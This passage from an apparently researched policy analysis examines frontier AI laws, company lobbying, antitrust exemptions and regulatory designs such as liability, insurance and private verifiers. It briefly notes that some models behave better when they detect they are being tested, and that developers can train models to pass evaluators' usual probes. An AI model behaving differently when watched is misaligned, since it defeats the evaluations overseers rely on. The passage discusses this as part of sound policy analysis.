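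Large developers have also published safety frameworks, but many did so before any law required it. Twenty AI companies had promised similar measures at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and according to New York's law, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 turned those documents into enforceable commitments. There isn't yet good evidence that it has led to more safety work.

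OpenAI's record shows that a company can publish a new safety document without clearly changing its practice. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges at least three violations of SB 53.

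OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It did assess the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyberattack risk, but the Midas Project says that policy doesn't cover loss of control. If a court found three violations, the fines would total at most $3 million, or 0.03% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion.

California's attorney general does not appear to have acted on the complaint by early December 2026, and there is no sign that the EU has fined any developer under its rules for general-purpose models. However, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan,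 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it can probably examine only a few models closely.

The most prominent restrictions on releases had other causes. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. No regulator ordered this, though Anthropic could have been penalised under SB 53 if its own framework required the restriction and it had ignored that requirement. In June, the US government used export controls to block non-citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Five large developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI, have also agreed to let a federal centre test their models before release. CSIS describes the federal framework for such access as voluntary.

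In 2024 Meta said it would keep its next Llama models that handle images out of the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. The dispute was mainly about data protection rather than the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models did not begin until a year later.

No frontier developer has clearly entered or left a market because of these laws, but this doesn't show that the laws are harmless to competition. Few companies try to enter at the frontier in any year, New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, and the revenue threshold in the American laws exempts most newcomers. An effect on entry is more likely to appear in Europe, where new developers get no such exemption, but regulators there have been able to impose fines for only four months.

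It is also too early to say whether careless incumbents have improved. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. Researchers could use that as a baseline to see whether the other four catch up. From January 2027, California must also publish yearly summaries of critical incidents that don't name the developers involved. The summaries may show whether serious incidents are becoming more common, but they won't help customers tell careful developers from careless ones.

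## What AI companies have lobbied for, promised and dropped

Companies had to take positions on these laws before anyone could measure the effects, so their positions are evidence of who expected to gain. The evidence is weak because a careful incumbent has both safety and commercial reasons to support regulation. Large developers may also support a common rule without wanting to exclude competitors, since in the racing models such a rule can benefit every firm.

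The details of what a company asks for are better evidence of its motives than its support for a law. Suppose an established developer supports a testing law, and we think it equally likely that it wants to reward care or to keep newcomers out. Suppose also that it would propose exempting small firms 60% of the time if it wanted to reward care, and 20% of the time if it wanted to keep newcomers out. If it proposes the exemption, the probability that it wants to reward care rises from 50% to 75%. Anthropic's federal proposal includes such an exemption, but a company might also include one to win votes.

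Anthropic has told investors that the rules it supports could hurt it. In the filing for its public share offering, quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), the company warns that these rules could "slow our growth relative to competitors" and that regulators might treat it more strictly than less transparent companies. However, companies can face lawsuits for omitting a risk from such a filing, so their lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. The filing shows that Anthropic considered these harms possible, but the company may still have expected to gain overall.

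### How experts expect capture to happen

People who study industry influence on AI policy mostly worry that it will make rules too weak. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues report 17 interviews with policy experts from January and February 2024. They count a law as regulatory capture only if it is bad and industry had a part in it.

The table below lists the channels of influence that the experts named most often.

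| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Shaping which problems officials consider, for example by warning that rules would lose the US a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research, or supplying computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, such as what data went into them |
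| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage |

Most of the experts feared these channels would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said developers weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't yet made their products commercially successful. The other thought such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

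The commercial argument is now out of date. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row before its share offering. The argument about training costs still applies to companies that train frontier models from scratch, but not to start-ups that adapt them.

A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, so that competitors have to match them while the large companies spend nothing extra. This is how the careful incumbent gained in the earlier worked example. Such a law would be good for safety if the practices work, but it might force a careful entrant that uses different methods to replace its own.

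New companies lobby too. Two of the experts mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI start-up Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have covered Mistral. So an exemption for small developers can itself result from lobbying, as Stigler found with small oil refiners.

Wei and colleagues interviewed nobody from companies that develop general-purpose models and found some of their experts through people they knew. The interviews took place before any of the laws in the previous section took effect. Most of the experts did not think US policy had already been captured.

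Later researchers are more alarmed. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture and finds 249 cases of them in 100 articles. The articles cover the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The researchers chose moments when lobbying was likely to be in the news, so the count can't show how common capture is or how often it changed a rule.

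Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), a journal article that Longterm Wiki summarises, is closer to the entrenchment account. It argues that safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage. This is plausible for AI, where few outsiders can judge whether a required test is necessary. But a developer can also use that ignorance to argue that a necessary test is useless, so capture could make a rule either too strict or too lax.

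### Positions on state and federal rules

If incumbents expect safety rules to protect them, they should ask for demanding rules with high fixed costs. The table below compares this prediction with the positions of several developers and one investment firm. The positions on California's vetoed SB 1047 and its replacement, SB 53, come mainly from letters and public statements made at the time.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal rules (2026) |
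| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Opposed the first version, then cautiously favoured the amended one | Endorsed it | Proposed mandatory testing and power to block releases, then circulated a weaker draft bill |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Opposed it, but later asked California to strengthen it | Proposed mandatory audits and evaluations |
| Google | Opposed it | Trade groups it belongs to opposed it | Demis Hassabis favours a standards body that the industry pays for |
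| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | Unclear | Musk backed Anthropic's call for a slowdown |
| Meta, then the leading US developer of open models | Opposed it | Trade groups it belongs to opposed it | Signed a voluntary accord |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in start-ups | Opposed it | Criticised it | Has campaigned for federal law to override state rules |

The prediction mostly fails before 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although they could have afforded its audits more easily than a newcomer. Their opposition fits Peltzman's history of industry resistance. It also fits the worked example, in which the careless incumbent did best without a rule. Investors in start-ups opposed the bill too, so neither opposing nor supporting it was a sign of being an established company.

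Lansing says that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, which is true of the bill's first version. Anthropic objected that the state could penalise a developer before any harm had occurred, and legislators narrowed that power. In August 2024 the company told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Anthropic used its influence to weaken the bill, but it also came closer to supporting it than most of its large competitors did.

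The companies' public statements may overstate their support for regulation. Wei and colleagues note that many firms that favour rules in public are much less supportive in private. A congressional staffer they interviewed said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A developer can therefore endorse a bill while its trade association lobbies against it.

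OpenAI gave a different reason for opposing SB 1047, saying that AI safety was a matter for the federal government and that separate state laws would create a patchwork. A single federal law would reduce the fixed cost of compliance, which should help small developers most relative to their sales. But the existing state laws follow nearly the same template and already exempt most newcomers from the fuller duties, so overriding them now would mainly relieve the incumbents they cover. If the federal law were weaker, careless incumbents would gain most, because they have the most work left to do to comply with the state laws.

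In 2026 the large developers began asking for more regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed mandatory outside evaluation at the federal level, which is closer to what the entrenchment account predicts. OpenAI's request to California is harder to interpret because it followed the Hugging Face break-in and may have been a reaction to the break-in itself or to the bad publicity.

### Anthropic's June framework and its October bill

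According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require developers above its thresholds to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them within six months of the rules taking effect. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators.

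Some of these details would help careful developers. If companies couldn't choose their own evaluators, careless ones couldn't look for a lenient one, and those that already test their models well would lose little. Anthropic also wanted the thresholds reviewed every year and eventually based on models' capabilities instead of computing power. Capability thresholds would cover a small developer with a dangerous model, which would improve safety but could also bring more entrants under the rules.

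Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In August David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That reply counters the claim that requiring approval kills an industry, but it doesn't address whether approval keeps new firms out, as it seems to have done with some medical devices.

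On 16 October, Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress without announcing it, and the criticism now came from safety advocates. They called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Lansing reports that the threshold was a risk of killing more than 50 people.

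The word "imminent" matters more than the number of deaths. Suppose a model helps amateurs with pathogens enough to create a 1% chance per year of an outbreak that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, but a court might well decide that the harm is not imminent. The developer would then have little reason to fear that the government would block its model, however little it had spent on safety.

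The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the plan that Amodei published in November would make federal law a minimum standard, so states could be stricter.

The October bill fits the fears of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed better than it fits the entrenchment account. A company trying to shut out newcomers would gain little from unlicensed evaluators or a blocking power that courts would rarely allow. The bill's wording is consistent with Anthropic having weakened it for its own benefit or because it thought Congress would not pass anything stronger.

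### The call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic adopted the evaluator proposal without waiting for others. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that Amodei feared swarms of rogue AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

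Rival chief executives responded quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised evaluators the same kind of access, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis thought the direction was right but said the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

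The racing models would lead us to expect their agreement if developers think the danger is high, but we would also expect it if the four incumbents want less competition. The executives had other reasons too. Three days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned and publicly warned that the company was acting irresponsibly, and Musk's company sells Anthropic data centre capacity. Endorsing a slowdown in principle also committed them to little, since nobody had yet said how slow it would be.

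Critics focused on Anthropic's position in the market. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating power with Anthropic. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race when it wanted to slow it down.

A slowdown that applied to every AI company would preserve the leader's advantage, while one that applied only to the most capable models would reduce it. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability, its closest rival scores 94, and both gain 3 points a month. The rival is then two months behind. If a rule slows both to 1 point a month, the rival needs six months instead of two to reach the leader's present level. If the rule slows only the leader to that rate, the rival catches up in three months.

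Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and runs the investment firm 8VC, has criticized Anthropic despite having money in it. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* quotes him as saying of OpenAI and Anthropic that "we don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". He was objecting mainly to people close to the two companies who fund outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. If the rules entrenched Anthropic, his shares should gain value, which makes his warning more credible than a competitor's. But 8VC also invests in other technology companies, some of which might have to comply with the rules, which gives him a financial reason to oppose them.

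The government's first response was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A voluntary accord creates no barrier to entry, but it gives careless companies little reason to change.

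Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with a plan for legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace of AI development. Sacks called it regulatory capture, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Within six weeks, the company's federal proposals had been criticized both as too weak and as a way to control the market. Both criticisms can be right, because a law can burden newcomers with paperwork and still demand too little of incumbents, as the paperwork-only rule in the worked example does.

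### The request for an antitrust exemption

Competing AI developers that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which generally forbids firms to restrict output together. Developers would argue that a delay protects the public, but American courts are wary of this kind of defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

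In a 2024 submission, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. Felstead (2025) quotes the submission in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* and argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can stop developers from working together. Felstead also argues that Congress could create protections modelled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing.

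The forms of cooperation that Felstead describes would have very different effects on competition. Developers could test one another's models, share incident reports or pool computing power for safety work. None of these has to limit what they sell, and pooled computing power could help a small, careful developer that can't afford enough of its own. An agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold is riskier for competition because it directly restricts what the companies produce.

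Proposals in 2026 included both narrow and broad exemptions. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July, with a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. In September, Amodei asked for permission to coordinate a slower pace. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow this.

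The response was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A week later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

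The companies may not need a new antitrust exemption for most safety work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the law already permits more of it than the dispute suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing principles are enough even for a coordinated slowdown, so lawyers haven't settled that question.

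Ferguson's suspicion is more justified for a private agreement than for a law. With an exemption, incumbents could decide how slowly to go and whom to consult, then change the terms without a public vote. The agreement also wouldn't bind companies that refused to join, so a careless entrant could overtake the careful firms that had signed. A law that set a common speed limit would avoid both problems, though lobbyists might still influence its wording.

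### Whether caution pays without a rule

Careful developers would not need a law to protect them from careless rivals if customers, employees and investors rewarded caution enough. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies partly on such rewards. In November he added that the mechanism works best for the leading company, which is better able to get others to follow. If so, a careful incumbent gains more from its reputation than an equally careful entrant does.

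Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

In the racing models, a developer acting alone reasons this way. The argument also suits a company that wants to keep selling. Whatever the motive, a developer that presents itself as careful chose not to commit to a pause that its rivals might ignore, which suggests that it did not expect the market to make up for what it would lose by pausing.

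Anthropic's later choices show roughly how much it will limit itself voluntarily. Parekh reports that the company already applies a 14-day version of its speed limit on self-improvement. Amodei suggests that the law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthropic's own wait may be shorter partly because it is cautious about trying a new procedure, but the company is probably also worried about its competitors.

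A developer that refuses a customer can lose business but attract other customers. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company" (quoted in Lansing), and the government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's products. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department, which it said had similar limits. Within days, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

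The downloads suggest that some consumers reward a public refusal. But those consumers were responding to a famous political dispute, and a developer that quietly spends an extra month testing for biological risks gets no such attention. A start-up that lost its largest customer might also fail before it found new ones.

Delays provide even less evidence. In August OpenAI said that it would slow the development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, and it later released the model. To measure the delay's effect on OpenAI's business, we would need to know how many customers chose a competitor in the meantime and how many would have left after a serious cyberattack. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He has an interest in saying so, and if he is right, the commercial benefits of those decisions did not fully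 make up for the losses.

Anthropic's commercial success doesn't show that safety attracts customers. Its customers may have chosen Claude because it writes good code, and its revenue may have funded its safety work rather than resulted from it. A fair test would compare sales of two models of similar ability and price, one from a more careful developer than the other.

Researchers could make that comparison with a choice experiment, showing company buyers pairs of contracts that vary in price, performance and safety testing and asking which they would sign. If buyers split evenly between a tested model at $110,000 and an otherwise identical untested one at $100,000, the testing would be worth about $10,000 to a typical buyer. The experiment should measure separately what buyers would pay for testing against faults that would hurt them, such as leaked records, and against dangers to outsiders,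 such as help with a biological weapon. They would probably pay more for the first. People often say they would pay more for a good cause than they do when the money is real, so the answers would be an upper estimate. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind for frontier models.

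## Regulatory designs that could reward safety spending

If customers and investors reward caution too weakly, lawmakers can add to the reward in many ways, from requiring approval for each model to funding safety research. This section compares these designs by whether a careful firm gains relative to a careless one, how much of the cost is fixed, and whether a firm can fake compliance. A careless firm that can fake compliance inexpensively gets the same reward as a careful one without paying for the safety work.

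### Permission before release

Pre-market approval stops a developer from selling a model until a regulator, or a body the regulator has licensed, accepts it. This helps careful developers because careless rivals can no longer reach customers first by skipping safety tests. But a model that barely passes gets the same permission as one that passes easily, so approval itself doesn't reward a developer for doing more than the minimum.

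In 2026 the US came close to a system of pre-release approval without passing a law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says OpenAI planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, first offered it only to a small group of trusted partners. In July the Trump administration cleared the model for broad release. An informal arrangement like this is probably worse for an entrant than a statutory one. It has no published criteria, no deadline and no right of appeal, and a company with a large Washington office can more easily find out what officials want.

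The main objection to requiring approval is that it can keep new firms out. Far more firms began making some medical devices after US regulators relaxed approval requirements, and most of the cost of an application doesn't depend on a firm's sales. Delay adds to that cost if the regulator is short of staff. Suppose it can review 12 models a year and developers submit 20. After three years, 24 models are waiting and a new applicant faces a two-year queue. Automatically approving models after a deadline would limit the wait, but it would also let untested models through.

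Safety is harder to fake when the regulator runs its own tests than when it reads the developer's results. But a developer can still train a model to refuse the kinds of requests testers usually make. Some models also behave better when they detect that they are being tested, even though no one at the company intended this.

### Documents and results

Lawmakers who don't want to approve each model can set a standard instead. Factory managers reported more innovation under standards that specified a result, but there is no accepted way to measure many AI dangers. Lawmakers can much more easily require documents, such as a risk assessment.

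*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how a company can satisfy such demands without reducing much risk. A vendor sells an AI system to a customer, such as a hospital. The vendor decides how easy the system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer buys only if the system reaches a required level of auditability, then decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the customer can use the findings to win compensation or leave, and leaving is expensive once staff have built their work around the system. The regulator can punish only the harm it can prove.

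The vendor therefore makes the system exactly as auditable as the rule requires, because going further would cost more and make penalties more likely. If the vendor also prevents less harm than would be best for society, Burnat and Davidson call the outcome "proxy compliance".

In the paper's numerical example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor lowers it only to 37%. Making it easier for customers to leave reduces the probability to 27%, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero.

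The same example shows what happens to a careful vendor. The vendor's total cost is

e² ÷ 2 + (0.6 − e) × (p + Δ),

where e is the reduction in the probability of harm, p is the chance that the vendor's records or the customer's monitoring expose the harm, and Δ is the extra exposure that independent audits create. A careful vendor that removes all the risk sets e at 0.6 and pays 0.18. A vendor that chooses the most profitable level without audits spends about 0.03 on prevention and expects to pay 0.08 in penalties, or roughly 0.10 in total. The customer buys from either, so the careful vendor is simply 0.08 worse off.

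With the strong audits in the example (Δ = 1), the same careless behaviour would cost about 0.47, and the careful vendor would be 0.29 better off. Weaker audits would also be enough, because once Δ reaches about 0.42, removing all the risk is the vendor's most profitable choice, however hard it is for customers to leave.

Documents still have some value in this model if they are informative. With no audits and high switching costs, doubling the required level of auditability would lower the probability of harm from 37% to about 25%. Burnat and Davidson also identify two remedies that don't rely on evidence the vendor controls: incident reports that go directly to the regulator, and liability tied to the harm itself.

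The model has no competing vendors and leaves out the cost of audits, so it can't show whether audits would keep out new entrants. Its evidence from real companies is also limited. Burnat and Davidson cite research which found that AI companies only partly kept their voluntary promises to the White House. Proxy compliance could explain this, but so could slowness or disorganisation.

### Paying for harm afterwards

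Liability adds little fixed cost in advance, apart from legal advice. Under strict liability, developers pay for harm they cause whether or not they were negligent, so no inspector needs to judge how careful they were. Under a negligence rule, a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care, and a careless developer may persuade the court that it did by producing extensive documentation.

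Liability directly rewards care when a company can pay for the harm it causes. If a careful developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm and a careless one has a 1.9% chance, the careful developer should expect to pay $1 million a year and the careless one $19 million. But a careless start-up with only $50 million in assets can't pay more than that, so it should expect to pay at most $950,000 a year, slightly less than a careful incumbent. Small device makers responded weakly to liability, probably for the same reason.

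When a harm is hard to trace to one developer, a law can specify who pays. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal to Congress includes liability for severe harms, with no general exemption, but states it only as a principle. Khan thinks the rest of the proposal depends on turning that principle into a workable standard. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

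### Insurance premiums that follow care

Compulsory insurance converts a small chance of an unpayable bill into a yearly premium, so a careless start-up has to pay for its risk while it is still small. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a developer whose insurer will pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's own efforts to reduce risk more than offset the moral hazard.

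An insurer can make an AI developer bear part of each loss, base premiums on that developer's risk, monitor it, require particular safety practices, or refuse coverage. Insurers in other industries have done all of this, and some have paid for safety research. Others have underpriced risk to win customers, accepted superficial compliance, or encouraged clients to hide information. A law that only requires developers to carry some insurance could produce either result.

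The paper therefore recommends a mandate with several conditions:

- It should cover catastrophes and leave out routine faults. Customers already punish many of the routine ones, so insurance has less to add there.
- One specialised insurer should cover the few major developers. Competing insurers might win business by checking less.
- That insurer should ideally be a mutual, which belongs to the companies it insures. Members who share the cost of an accident have a reason to watch one another.
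- No developer should be able to insure itself through a company it owns, since it would only be moving its own money around.

The paper also finds that insurance works best alongside a law that makes one party pay regardless of fault. Its author works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the subject, though the company did not fund the research.

A single mutual could become a gatekeeper, because its incumbent members would set the terms on which an entrant could buy the insurance it legally needs. Lawmakers could require the mutual to cover every applicant under a published pricing method, with a right of appeal. Pricing is also difficult because no insurer has records of past AI catastrophes. The paper cites how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks, but an AI developer's risk may change with every new model.

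### Private verifiers and industry bodies

Governments can also license private organisations to check developers. An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given developers that passed such a check a defence against some injury lawsuits.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on a federal version, argues that the government can't run the tests itself because they don't exist yet. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification, says he wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could well produce better tests, but it could also produce lenient ones if developers choose and pay their verifiers.

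There is good evidence from outside AI on how paying verifiers differently affects safety. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors check some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most, but it suggests that who pays the verifier affects safety as well as reported compliance.

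The legal protection is harder to defend. If a careless developer and a careful one can both pass the same check, complete protection favours the careless one. In the liability example above, it would save the careless developer an expected $19 million a year and the careful one only $1 million. Device makers with a similar defence also had less reason to exceed the regulator's minimum. Lawmakers could limit these problems by protecting a developer from liability only for the kinds of harm that the verifier tested for, or by reducing its liability instead of removing it.

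An industry body with statutory powers would write rules for its members and could fine or expel them. US stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which a federal agency oversees. Developers would be harder to fool than most officials because they know the technology. Careful developers also have a reason to police the rest, because they all share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses the harm that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would do to every developer.

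The same powers can keep competitors out. In North Carolina, a dental board made up mostly of practising dentists told cheaper teeth-whitening businesses to stop trading. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because the state had not actively supervised it. An AI body would need that supervision, fees that rise with revenue, and enough outside members to outvote the incumbents.

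### Tax credits, government purchases and free tests

Some proposals use public money to make safety work more attractive, an approach sometimes called catalytic regulation. Who benefits most from a tax credit depends on which spending it covers. Suppose two companies are the same size, but one spends $20 million a year on safety and the other $5 million. A 25% credit on all safety spending gives the careful company $5 million and the careless one $1.25 million, though mostly for work they would have done anyway. A credit only on increases in spending wastes less money, but if both companies raise their spending to $25 million, the careless one receives $5 million and the careful one $1.25 million.

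A tax credit for safety spending imposes no fixed cost, but a start-up without profits has no tax to reduce, so it benefits only if the government pays the credit in cash. The larger problem is that companies can relabel ordinary work as safety research. Economists estimated that about a quarter of the research spending firms reported under a Chinese tax incentive was actually other expenses. AI developers would find relabelling easy, since work that makes a model follow instructions better can count as either safety or product development.

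Procurement preferences favour tested models when the government buys AI. Only companies that want the government's business bear the cost, which spares many start-ups but also leaves out careless developers that sell mainly to consumers. In Burnat and Davidson's model, vendors meet a purchasing requirement and do no more, so a buyer that checks only documents would get little safety for its money. Khan adds that the strength of such a testing requirement is limited by the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that would have to keep up with every frontier release. Governments can also use purchasing to penalise caution, as the US did when it stopped buying from Anthropic over the company's limits on military use.

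Publicly funded evaluations address the fixed cost most directly. According to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), a federal spending package allowed up to $10 million for CAISI and at least $55 million for the wider measurement programmes of the institute that houses it. If evaluating a frontier model costs $1.5 million, $10 million pays for six evaluations. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, a draft House bill in June would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. That would pay for 66 evaluations a year, with almost nothing left to develop new ones. Congress would still have had to provide the money separately.

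Free tests reward care only if the results have consequences, for example because the government publishes them. Another drawback of shared testing tools is that developers can train their models on them. Evaluators can keep some questions secret, but entrants then have less to practise on. Taxpayers may also object to paying for tests used by some of the world's most valuable companies, which is a reason to charge developers a levy instead.

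### The same bill charged in three ways

The following example uses invented figures to compare three ways of raising $20 million a year from two companies, a careful entrant with revenue of $100 million and a careless incumbent with revenue of $10 billion. As before, the careful company has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and the careless one has a 1.9% chance.

Under a flat fee, each company pays $10 million for its audit. With insurance, each pays a premium equal to the harm it is expected to cause, if we ignore the insurer's costs and profit. With subsidised audits, a public fund pays for both and recovers the money through a levy on revenue.

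| Method | Careful entrant pays | Careless incumbent pays | Incumbent's yearly saving if it halves its risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat audit fee | $10 million (10% of revenue) | $10 million (0.1%) | None |
| Premium scaled to measured risk | $1 million (1%) | $19 million (0.19%) | $9.5 million |
| Subsidised audit with a levy on revenue | $0.2 million (0.2%) | $19.8 million (0.2%) | None |

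The subsidised audit costs the entrant the least, but the entrant gets the subsidy for being small, whether or not it is careful. Only the premium rewards care, but it still takes about five times as large a share of revenue from the entrant as from the incumbent, because a small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's.

The premium loses its advantage if the insurer can't tell the companies apart. The insurer would charge both the average, 1% of $1 billion, which is the same $10 million as the flat fee. The premium also creates the strongest incentive to cheat. Suppose the incumbent could halve its true risk for $5 million a year, or spend $1 million to make its model look half as risky. Either would cut its premium by $9.5 million, so it would prefer the cheaper one. Under the other two methods, it would gain nothing from either.

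Using the two together would help, because a publicly funded audit could give the insurer a measurement for setting the premium, and neither the developer nor the insurer would choose the auditor. The companies would then pay more than $20 million in total, since they would owe both the levy and the premiums.

### Three federal bills

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who sets the standard and who does the testing.

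**The FRONTIER Act** relies on private verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

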